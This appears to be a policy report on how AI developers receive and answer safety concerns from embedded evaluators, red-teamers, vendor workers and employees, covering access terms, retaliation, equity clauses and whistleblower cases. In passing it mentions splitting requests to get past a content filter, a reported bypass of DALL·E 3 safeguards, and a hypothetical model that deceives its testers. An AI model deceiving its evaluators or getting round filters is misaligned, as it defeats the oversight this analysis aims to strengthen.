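Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo, and the research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

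| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | On a par with Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and documents |
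| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |
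| If they disagree about a redaction | METR can say publicly whether it was justified | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions | Transluce can appeal as far as the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and say if it mattered |

METR's terms are the strongest. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. NPR reported that by mid-November, one evaluator's report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development had led to calls for new regulation.

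But other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers, with only METR so far in the top one. Organisations in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. When a model report credits an outside organisation with testing the model, readers should check whether that organisation could publish its disagreements without the developer's approval.

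METR will assess OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Zvi says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and he thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. None of the four outside testers can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviewing employees helps evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the four seemed to have permission to do so.

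Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that disputes about access, redactions or other conditions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the only board committee that can delay a release. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. OpenAI's own staff have no such direct route under its Raising Concerns Policy, so for six weeks Transluce's assessors will have better access to the committee than employees do.

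Transluce can use this route to complain about the conditions of its work, but it has no stated right to an answer about a launch. Suppose Transluce finds that an internal-only model deceives its testers, and OpenAI plans to release the model a week later. Transluce couldn't publish the finding before the release. It could include the finding in its report to the committee, but the report might not be ready in time. The agreement should let Transluce send urgent findings to the committee immediately.

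Some of OpenAI's caution is reasonable. Outsiders with deep access are a security risk, and METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about standards. The pilot is also a large improvement on six days, since Apollo's team of six will have about 500 working days between them.

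Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the employees whose dismissals from OpenAI are disputed blamed their contact with evaluators. Employees therefore need a written rule on what they can tell an evaluator. Anthropic's rule lets staff treat METR's team like colleagues except on a few listed subjects, and it is short enough to remember.

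Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The published terms do not require either company to respond to a finding before it launches a model.

### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.2 of the RSP gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings, according to Anthropic's log of changes. The power to approve reviewers may matter more than the right to request a review, because a company that picks its own reviewers can avoid strict ones.

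An outside tester can't make the trust use either power. The developer could easily change this by giving testers a contact address at the trust, whose members could then decide whether a concern justified a review. Reviews would still come too late for most launches.

METR's (2026) review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of a useful published disagreement. METR worked from the unredacted text and tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, so readers can tell when the reviewers have seen more than the public has. It also judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

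In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on models that could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It expected Anthropic to update the public version as the two had discussed. In many technical objections, the tester likewise thinks the model is probably safe but that the company hasn't shown it. A channel that accepts only claims of danger would reject these objections. METR published its review about three months after Anthropic had released the model, so the review could improve the next report but not the launch.

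### Workers hired through vendors

Vendors supply many of the people who rate a model's answers and write hostile prompts for it. Suppose one of these workers, rather than the developer's own tester, finds the weak filter on the Thursday evening before a Tuesday launch.

Under OpenAI's footnote for agency workers, the employer hears a concern first and informs OpenAI "as appropriate", which lets the employer decide whether OpenAI learns of the problem. But the footnote doesn't apply to AI Safety Concerns, so a worker who finds a weak filter can go straight to Compliance or the Integrity Line.

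She would have to read a client's policy quite closely to work that out. If she follows the footnote instead, her supervisor may read the message on Friday and an account manager may raise it with OpenAI on Monday. The first person at OpenAI to hear it would probably be on the team that bought the vendor's services, and they would hear it the evening before the launch. The two working days would be gone even though nobody had behaved badly.

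Anthropic "encourages" its extended workforce to report breaches of the RSP. This is welcome, but it doesn't guarantee the worker a reply or protection from her own employer. The RSP probably doesn't cover this filter, so the encouragement wouldn't help here anyway.

Both companies could fix this with two sentences: "You can report a concern about a model directly to us at any time. You do not need to tell your employer first." The vendor's contract should forbid it from punishing anyone who reports a concern, and should release its workers from any confidentiality clause that would restrict such reports. The reporting address should appear in the software the workers use, since they may have no access to the developer's internal pages.

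Developers may worry that a large vendor workforce would submit too many poor reports. A simple button for flagging a suspected safety failure would handle this better than a formal report. One flag might be a mistake, but if ten workers flagged the same kind of failure in a day, it would be worth having an engineer investigate, even outside working hours.

### Safe harbour and shared flaw reports

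Many people who find faults in AI models have no contract with the developer. They are academics or hobbyists with ordinary accounts, and a company's terms of service may forbid what they do to test a safeguard. The company could suspend their accounts or, in principle, sue them.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the research. Because attackers could also claim to be researchers, the paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could vouch for genuine ones, and that companies should let researchers appeal suspensions.

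Longpre and other colleagues went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, developer programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws, much as software firms pay for reports of security bugs, and shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone affected. With the weak filter, for example, if splitting a request gets past one company's safeguards, it may well get past its competitors' too, so a researcher who tells only one company could leave the others exposed.

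A shared collection of working attacks would be a target for thieves. The shared report could instead describe only the type of failure, and each company could ask the researcher for the details it needs.

These proposals mostly concern models that are already public, because strangers can't test a model before launch. They also matter for the next release, since a developer that received five reports of split requests defeating its last filter should have to show that the new filter stops them. Invited testers also need a version of the safe harbour in their contracts, so that the developer doesn't expel someone who goes slightly beyond the agreed tests in good faith.

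### Contract terms that make an objection count

OpenAI has published some of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers, which is a good start. The following terms deal with what happens when a tester objects. A developer could put them in its standard agreement:

1. **A recipient outside the product team.** "You can send any concern about this model or its release to [name], who does not work on the product and has no bonus tied to its launch. If [name] has not replied within 24 hours, you can write to [board member]."
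2. **An answer before launch.** "If you send a concern at least 48 hours before the launch, we will answer it in writing before we launch. The people approving the release will see both your concern and our answer."
3. **A right to publish disagreement.** "Once the model is public, you can publish your conclusions and the fact that we disagreed. We can remove only customer data, trade secrets and working methods of attack, and you can say that we did so."
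4. **Payment that does not depend on findings.** "We will pay the agreed fee on the agreed dates, whatever you find. We will not end your work because you raised a concern."
5. **Freedom to take advice.** "You can discuss a concern with other testers on this project and with your own lawyer."

The 48-hour limit gives testers a reason to report early and the company a fair chance to reply. Later reports should go to whoever is on call for the launch, who can still order a hold. The fifth term addresses cases like that of Labenz, who says he lost his place after consulting a fellow tester.

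Lawyers will worry most about testers' right to publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the seven principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September is time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a method of attack, which would help criminals until the company patches the flaw. But it shouldn't apply to a tester's conclusion that the evidence was too thin, because criminals can't use that.

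A firm can receive its full fee and still soften a report in the hope of further business. Anthropic is paying Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's tie to OpenAI could have been even closer. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

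Transluce avoids the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desks. METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, can also afford to turn down fees. Individual red-teamers usually can't, and it would be unfair to expect skilled people to work for nothing to seem independent. A developer can reduce the pressure by paying them in advance and having somebody outside the product team decide whom to invite next time. It should offer these terms without waiting for testers to ask, since an individual on a two-week contract has little bargaining power.

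## Protecting people who report from retaliation

Retaliation is any adverse treatment of a person for raising a concern, and it is often hard to prove. An outside tester who objects to a release may lose the next contract, and an employee can lose her salary, shares worth several times as much, and access to the models her work depends on.

### How it happens

Suppose the tester's report about the filter delays the March launch by two days and annoys a large customer. Nobody threatens her. In early April her manager leaves her out of planning for the next model because he wants a smaller group. In May the security team reduces the number of people who can use unreleased models, and she loses access. She can no longer run the tests she was hired for, so her July review records a drop in output. In September the company reorganises and cuts her job.

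Each step has an ordinary explanation, and four people may have taken them without discussing her report. It may not have been retaliation. The table shows what an investigator could check.

| Action | What she loses | Likely explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Salary and unvested shares | A broken rule, or a reorganisation | What happened to others who did the same thing |
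| Exclusion from projects and meetings | The information she needs to spot the next problem | A smaller group works faster | Invitation lists before and after the report |
| Loss of model access | The ability to do her job or repeat her test | Security | Who else lost access that day, and who chose the names |
| Poor review | Bonus, new share grants, good standing before the next layoffs | Performance | Earlier reviews, and whether the reviewer knew of the report |
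| Threat to equity | Money she has already earned | The terms she signed | The documents, and who else received them |

Loss of model access is the form of retaliation most particular to AI. An evaluator without access can't answer an investigator's questions about her own finding, and she will look unproductive within weeks. Developers also have good security reasons to restrict access, so a manager who wants to punish her can cite one as a pretext.

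### Why shares make staff easy to pressure

AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares or options to buy shares. Employees earn these gradually, often over four years, in a process called vesting. Those who leave forfeit whatever has not vested. At many companies nothing vests until the end of the first year, so a person dismissed after eleven months leaves with no shares.

Suppose a tester joins with shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she keeps $750,000 worth and loses $1.25 million. If the share price has tripled, the shares she loses are worth $3.75 million. Another employer could match her salary, but it would grant shares at today's price, so she couldn't recover the growth.

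Her vested shares are also hard to sell. Staff of a private company usually have to wait for it to arrange a sale to investors, and it may decide who can take part. If she holds options, she may have to buy the shares within months of leaving and pay tax on the gain, without being able to sell any to raise the money. A former employer can therefore affect her finances for years. Most of this problem goes away if the company lists on a stock market, because she can then sell to anyone, but her unvested shares remain at risk.

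### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI went further. It routinely asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, and made their vested shares depend on it. According to U.S. Senate (2024), a letter to Sam Altman published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, anyone who broke the agreement stood to lose all the equity they had earned. The Information adds that staff had to sign to keep it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the 2024 open letter, refused the agreement and expected to forfeit shares that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth.

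The news site Vox revealed the terms in mid-May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI wide power to cancel equity, though a signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Within days OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. By the end of July it had told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former staff and updated its paperwork.

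Whistleblowers had meanwhile complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 July. Their letter alleged four faults in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
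- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

These are the complainants' allegations, not findings by the SEC. The complainants also argued that the SEC should act even though OpenAI was already changing its contracts, because other AI companies would otherwise keep signalling to staff that they should stay quiet.

Even if Altman is right that OpenAI never cancelled any shares, the clause threatening to do so still put pressure on everyone who left. A company can benefit from such a threat without carrying it out, and the people it silences leave no record of what they would have said. Counting cancelled shares would therefore miss most of the harm, so whoever designs a reporting channel has to read the agreements.

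A non-disparagement clause stops a person from criticising the company, even using public facts. If the company withdraws the clause, she still has a duty of confidentiality, which stops her from revealing what only insiders know. A former OpenAI tester can now say she thinks a release was reckless, but she may still be unable to describe the test that convinced her. Some confidentiality is necessary, but the agreement should state that it never prevents a report to a public authority or to the developer's own board.

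### Anthropic's change of terms

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, on milder terms. In summer 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong alleged that some former employees had signed agreements they could not mention. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and was now removing them from its standard agreements. He added that people who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

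Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now commits the company not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. If the company offers an agreement with such a clause, the clause will not cover safety concerns or stop anyone from disclosing that it exists.

That is a good commitment, but it still allows clauses on other subjects, and the line between those subjects and safety is unclear. Suppose a former employee wants to write that an executive misled colleagues about a launch date. She might think this is about safety, while a lawyer might call it a complaint about management. If she could lose a severance payment by getting this wrong, she will probably say nothing. Anthropic would lose little by dropping the clauses altogether, since defamation law would still protect it against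 false statements.

### Dismissals in dispute

In several cases, a developer has dismissed someone who raised concerns and has either denied any connection or not yet responded publicly. The most recent case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in autumn 2026. Three earlier cases involve quite different explanations.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. He had written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. In June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had given him a formal warning over this and later told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of warning him again. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for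 comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that the security concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, led to his departure.

Both sides agree that he raised the concerns and that OpenAI objected to his sharing information. They disagree about which of these mattered, but both could have. A company may have a valid reason to discipline someone and still choose a harsher penalty because he has been a nuisance.

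Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that wrote the rules for using its products. She opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. According to the Greek site Sofokleous10, which summarised the Wall Street Journal's reporting, she doubted that OpenAI could reliably keep minors out or block material exploiting children, and worried that users would become more attached to AI personalities. Members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being also asked the company to reconsider.

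OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence and about three months after Altman announced the feature. *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Her published comments deny the discrimination but don't claim that OpenAI dismissed her for her views, so outsiders who call this retaliation are relying mainly on the order of events.

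The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* summarises the account of Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who has taken his case to court. Kim says that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing of the Grok chatbot, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and its parent, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

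Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in June, bases its first claim on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That may explain why the suit alleges that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts. An engineer who had warned only that Grok was dangerous would have had a weaker case. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) notes that a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others came months before the suit. The uproar makes Kim's worries look sensible, but it isn't evidence of why xAI fired him.

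No court or independent reviewer has published a finding on any of the three cases. The companies hold most of the evidence, such as managers' messages about the dismissal, and privacy law gives them some reason not to release it. Colleagues therefore have to guess why the person was dismissed, and a cautious colleague will assume it was retaliation.

### What the two policies protect

Anthropic has a separate policy on retaliation for reports about the RSP, so the table compares OpenAI's policy with the RSP's own wording.

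| Safeguard | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of retaliation | Any adverse action because someone used the policy, or meant to discourage concerns; includes reduced responsibilities and isolation | None; promises to "protect reporters from retaliation" |
| Helping a colleague or an investigation | Protected | Not mentioned |
| Refusing to take part | Protected if the act is Misconduct | Not mentioned |
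| Later check on the reporter | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for certain cases | Not mentioned |
| Limits on non-disparagement terms | Not mentioned | Yes, for safety concerns |

OpenAI's definition of retaliation is better because it names subtle forms as well as dismissal. It also protects a colleague who files a report on someone else's behalf. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which seems reasonable, since a person who reports a concern may also be bad at her job. But a retaliating manager will usually describe the retaliation as performance management. The policy should make the exclusion depend on evidence, for example by requiring the manager to show that he raised the problem before the report or that he treats others the same way.

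The definition could also miss people whom managers wrongly suspect of reporting. If a manager punishes the wrong person for an anonymous report, that person has not used the policy, so she would have to argue that the manager meant to discourage others. That is harder to prove than the manager's mistake about who wrote the report.

Protection for refusing to take part has a similar limit. An evaluator who refuses to delete a failed run is probably covered if deleting it would break a law or policy. An engineer who refuses to switch on a model she thinks is dangerous is not covered if the model has passed every required step.

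OpenAI's procedure for Misconduct includes a check 30 to 45 days after an investigation ends for "certain types of concerns", such as retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces. A safety concern doesn't get a formal investigation, so the tester would receive a check only if she complained of retaliation first. Even then, OpenAI says only that it "may" contact her.

The check would also come too early. If the policy did give her one 30 to 45 days after the March launch, it would fall in April, when she had missed some planning meetings but the review and the reorganisation were still months away. Contact after one month, six months and a year would catch much more and take a few minutes each time.

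Anthropic's separate policy treats internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected activity. AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. It may be California's SB 53, under which a developer that violates its published safety framework can also violate state law, but that law would do little for staff in London. Anthropic promises to check compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews, and AIWI called Anthropic the first leading AI developer to do so publicly.

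### Why a promise may not bind the company

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law or contract forbids. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it clearly says so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim it. It adds that American technology companies' contracts typically preserve management's full discretion. In OpenAI's policy, AIWI found no binding language and nothing telling staff that the promise of protection may be voluntary.

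An employee could argue that the developer's anti-retaliation policy had become an implied term of her contract. California courts sometimes accept such arguments, but a signed at-will agreement makes them much harder to win. The developer can also rewrite the policy at any time. In a 2024 letter, Warren's office asked Altman which document would govern if OpenAI's handbook conflicted with its employment and exit agreements. Employees should be able to find the answer before they report.

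A promise not to retaliate has some use even if it is unenforceable. It gives the company grounds to discipline a manager who retaliates, and breaking it is embarrassing. But these benefits depend on senior people wanting to keep the promise, and they are least likely to want that when the concern is about their own decision to launch.

Whistleblower statutes fill part of this gap, but they mostly cover reports of lawbreaking. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. That objection hardly applies to protections written into a contract, because the company drafts the contract and can exclude trade secrets.

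### Terms that would make protection enforceable

The simplest fix is to put the promise in the employment contract:

> We will not dismiss you, reduce your pay or model access, or treat you worse in any other way because you raised a safety concern in good faith, or because someone believed you had. This term overrides the at-will clause. We cannot change it for concerns you have already raised.

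The contract should also adopt SB 53's rule that the burden of proof shifts to the company once an employee shows that her report contributed to the decision. Without this, she would have to prove a manager's motives from documents she no longer has access to.

Independent review of dismissals would settle more cases than lawsuits will. Before dismissing anyone who had reported a concern in the past year, the company would send the file to an outside employment lawyer or retired judge, who would have ten working days to decide whether the company would have dismissed someone who had never reported. The same review could apply to a loss of model access. In Aschenbrenner's case, the reviewer could have asked what happened to others who shared similar documents with outsiders; in Beiermeister's, how OpenAI had handled comparable accusations against executives who supported its launches; and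 in Kim's, whether xAI decided to dismiss him before or after his presentation was scheduled.

Checking planned dismissals for retaliation must not expose confidential reporters. Human resources could send every planned dismissal to the team that receives concerns. That team would pass the reporters' cases to a reviewer, along with an equal number of others chosen at random, so that a referral would not by itself show the manager that someone had reported a concern. A developer with 3,000 staff that dismisses 3% a year would send the team 90 cases. If one in 20 of those people had reported a concern, the reviewer would see about nine files a year, including the random ones.

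This check would miss anyone who reported anonymously. They would also struggle in court, because they would have to show that the company knew or suspected they were the reporter. The form should tell people this.

Many American employers require staff to take disputes to private arbitration, where colleagues may never learn what happened. Exempting retaliation claims from this requirement would let employees take them to court if they chose. The company would lose some privacy, but if it had acted properly, it could point to a public judgment instead of asking staff to trust its own account.

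**Equity terms** should protect both vested and unvested shares from retaliation. Keeping vested shares should never depend on what a person says, and former staff should be able to join share sales on the same terms as current staff. Unvested shares should keep vesting during the review, which would cost about $20,000 for the tester with the $2 million grant. If the reviewer finds retaliation, the remaining shares should vest immediately. At the original price, they would be worth $1.25 million, enough for a finance director to question the dismissal before it happens.

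**Legal funds** matter because people need advice before they report, and few can pay a lawyer after losing their income. AIWI offers defence grants and connects insiders with lawyers who work for free. A developer could pay into a fund run by an outside body, which would give any employee 20 hours with a lawyer of their choice and tell the company nothing about who used it. At $700 an hour, that is $14,000 a person. Relations between developers and such groups are not always good. According to The Information, one unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

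Filing a concern does not make a poor performer impossible to dismiss, though managers will worry that it does and some employees will file one for that reason. The reviewers ask only whether the company would have dismissed the person anyway, and a manager with a year of documented problems can show that in an afternoon. A manager who began documenting problems the week after the report will find this harder. Anyone who knowingly files a false report loses the protection.

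## When staff go to regulators or the press about a release

Some employees who get no useful answer internally take their concern outside the company, despite the risk to their jobs. Since 2023 journalists have reported four cases in enough detail to trace them from the first internal warnings to the company's public reply. The cases involve Google's Bard, Microsoft's Copilot Designer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the models OpenAI was testing before the Hugging Face break-in. In autumn 2026 many more insiders spoke out, though mostly about the pace of the whole industry.

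### Google's Bard

In February 2023, a Google employee posted an internal message calling the company's chatbot Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. According to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed. Google asked staff to test Bard shortly before releasing it in March. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) quotes one tester who called Bard "a pathological liar". Others received advice on landing a plane or scuba diving that could have killed anyone who followed it.

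These complaints were ordinary discussion, and nobody had to answer them. The formal objection came from two reviewers on the team of Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google. In March they submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process said Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the risks, according to a New York Times report carried by Communications Today.

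Gennai told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to comment on whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. 9to5Google reported that she also said the decision was not hers alone. In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, an anonymous former senior employee rejected her claim that previews did not normally go through those review steps.

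Even by Gennai's account, the people who approved the launch may not have learned that two reviewers wanted to stop it. Her corrections may have been right, but if the reviewers had filed a documented dissent, their recommendation would have reached the approvers alongside her corrections.

The press reports came out in April, about two months after the February message and within weeks of the launch. Google replied that it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles. It kept Bard online, with a notice that answers might be inaccurate.

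### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, did not help build Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. He tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). His case is the best documented of the four because his letters are public in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024).

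| Date | What Jones did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2023 | Told Microsoft about a way round the safeguards of DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Copilot Designer | Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did |
| 14 December | Published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3, and told his managers | His manager said Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it at once; he did |
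| The next month | Repeatedly asked the lawyers for their reasons and offered to help fix the fault | No reply |
| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to two senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general | He met Senate committee staff in February |
| 14 February | Asked Microsoft, on an internal forum for reaching senior leaders, to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily | More than 70,000 views; the product stayed available |
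| 6 March | Wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency | Wide press coverage; the FTC confirmed receipt |

Jones also met the senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer and sent several reports to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, whose email address reached five employees. He received no tracking number, knew of no deadline for a reply, and doubted that anyone watched the inbox round the clock. One of the product's senior leaders told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to them. If so, reports sent to the main address did not reach the people who could fix the fault. Jones pointed out that Microsoft already had a strong system for reporting cyber security threats and could have learned from it.

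Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Jones had been using internal channels for three months, and he quoted the same phrase in his letter to the board to dispute it.

By 8 March Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones had complained about, including "pro choice", and the tool refused to draw children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles. Jones had raised the rifle images in an internal post on 14 February, where he said he had reported them before. The problem had therefore gone unfixed for at least three weeks, then disappeared within two days of the press coverage.

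Microsoft's fixes mostly covered the examples reported in the news, and the tool still produced violent car crash scenes and Disney characters. Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool temporarily or, failing that, to add a warning to the product and change its Android age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

Some of his allegations remain unproven. He wanted the board to investigate whether Microsoft's lawyers had interfered with OpenAI's board, but he admitted he did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter on. Microsoft also had a legitimate worry about the LinkedIn letter, which announced that a partner's product had an unfixed weakness, although it did not explain how to exploit the weakness. Microsoft's lawyers could have explained this worry in an email the same day.

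When a developer builds on another company's model and an employee finds a fault in it, the developer should report the fault to the supplier, rather than leave that to the employee, and tell the employee what the supplier says. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board, so it could have got an answer much more easily than one engineer.

### Release dates at OpenAI

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week despite complaints from employees. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. Three people, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, told the paper that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry.

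A representative of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, gave a less alarming account. He realised in April that time would be short and agreed a fallback with leaders including chief technology officer Mira Murati. If the tests found anything worrying, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed, booked evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. He thought a week was enough, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach.

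Other developers should copy the fallback because it makes a bad test result much easier to act on. It doesn't address the staff's complaint, though, since a test that is too short may miss problems.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the launch had been stressful, but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* dates the outside red-teaming from early March to late June, so it continued for weeks after the launch. The testers may have been working on the features OpenAI had held back.

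OpenAI also promised to allow more time in future. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a Financial Times report of April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The promise didn't specify how much time OpenAI would allow, so an employee could not easily have reported a breach. A promise of at least 15 working days between the final version and the launch would have been much easier to hold the company to.

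The more serious case came to light in late September 2026. In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in because they feared OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full article, which DT Next carried, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

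Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company takes security reports and concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages.)

Both statements could be true, because a warning sent by email may not go through a company's concern channel. These employees reached the top of the company and got an answer, but it came from people trying to meet the release date. In a channel like OpenAI's, someone in Compliance would at least have had to log the warning and consider whether to escalate it. It is unclear whether the two employees also used such a channel. Staff who email an executive about a danger may not think of it as filing a report, so executives should forward these emails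 to the channel.

Better monitoring might not have prevented the break-in. But in August, a few weeks after the attack and before the Times article, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models that use tools. The attack probably prompted the change, which suggests that the employees had identified a real weakness.

Outsiders who reported security faults to OpenAI also struggled with its official route. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, told the Times that his team's report stalled in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding faults. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted the company's security chief and friends who worked there, an advantage most people who find faults don't have.

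### Objections to a company's direction

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by building AI faster than they could control it. His complaint was not about one release. In a New York Times article that The Irish Times carried, he described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, and said the Hugging Face attack had added to his worries.

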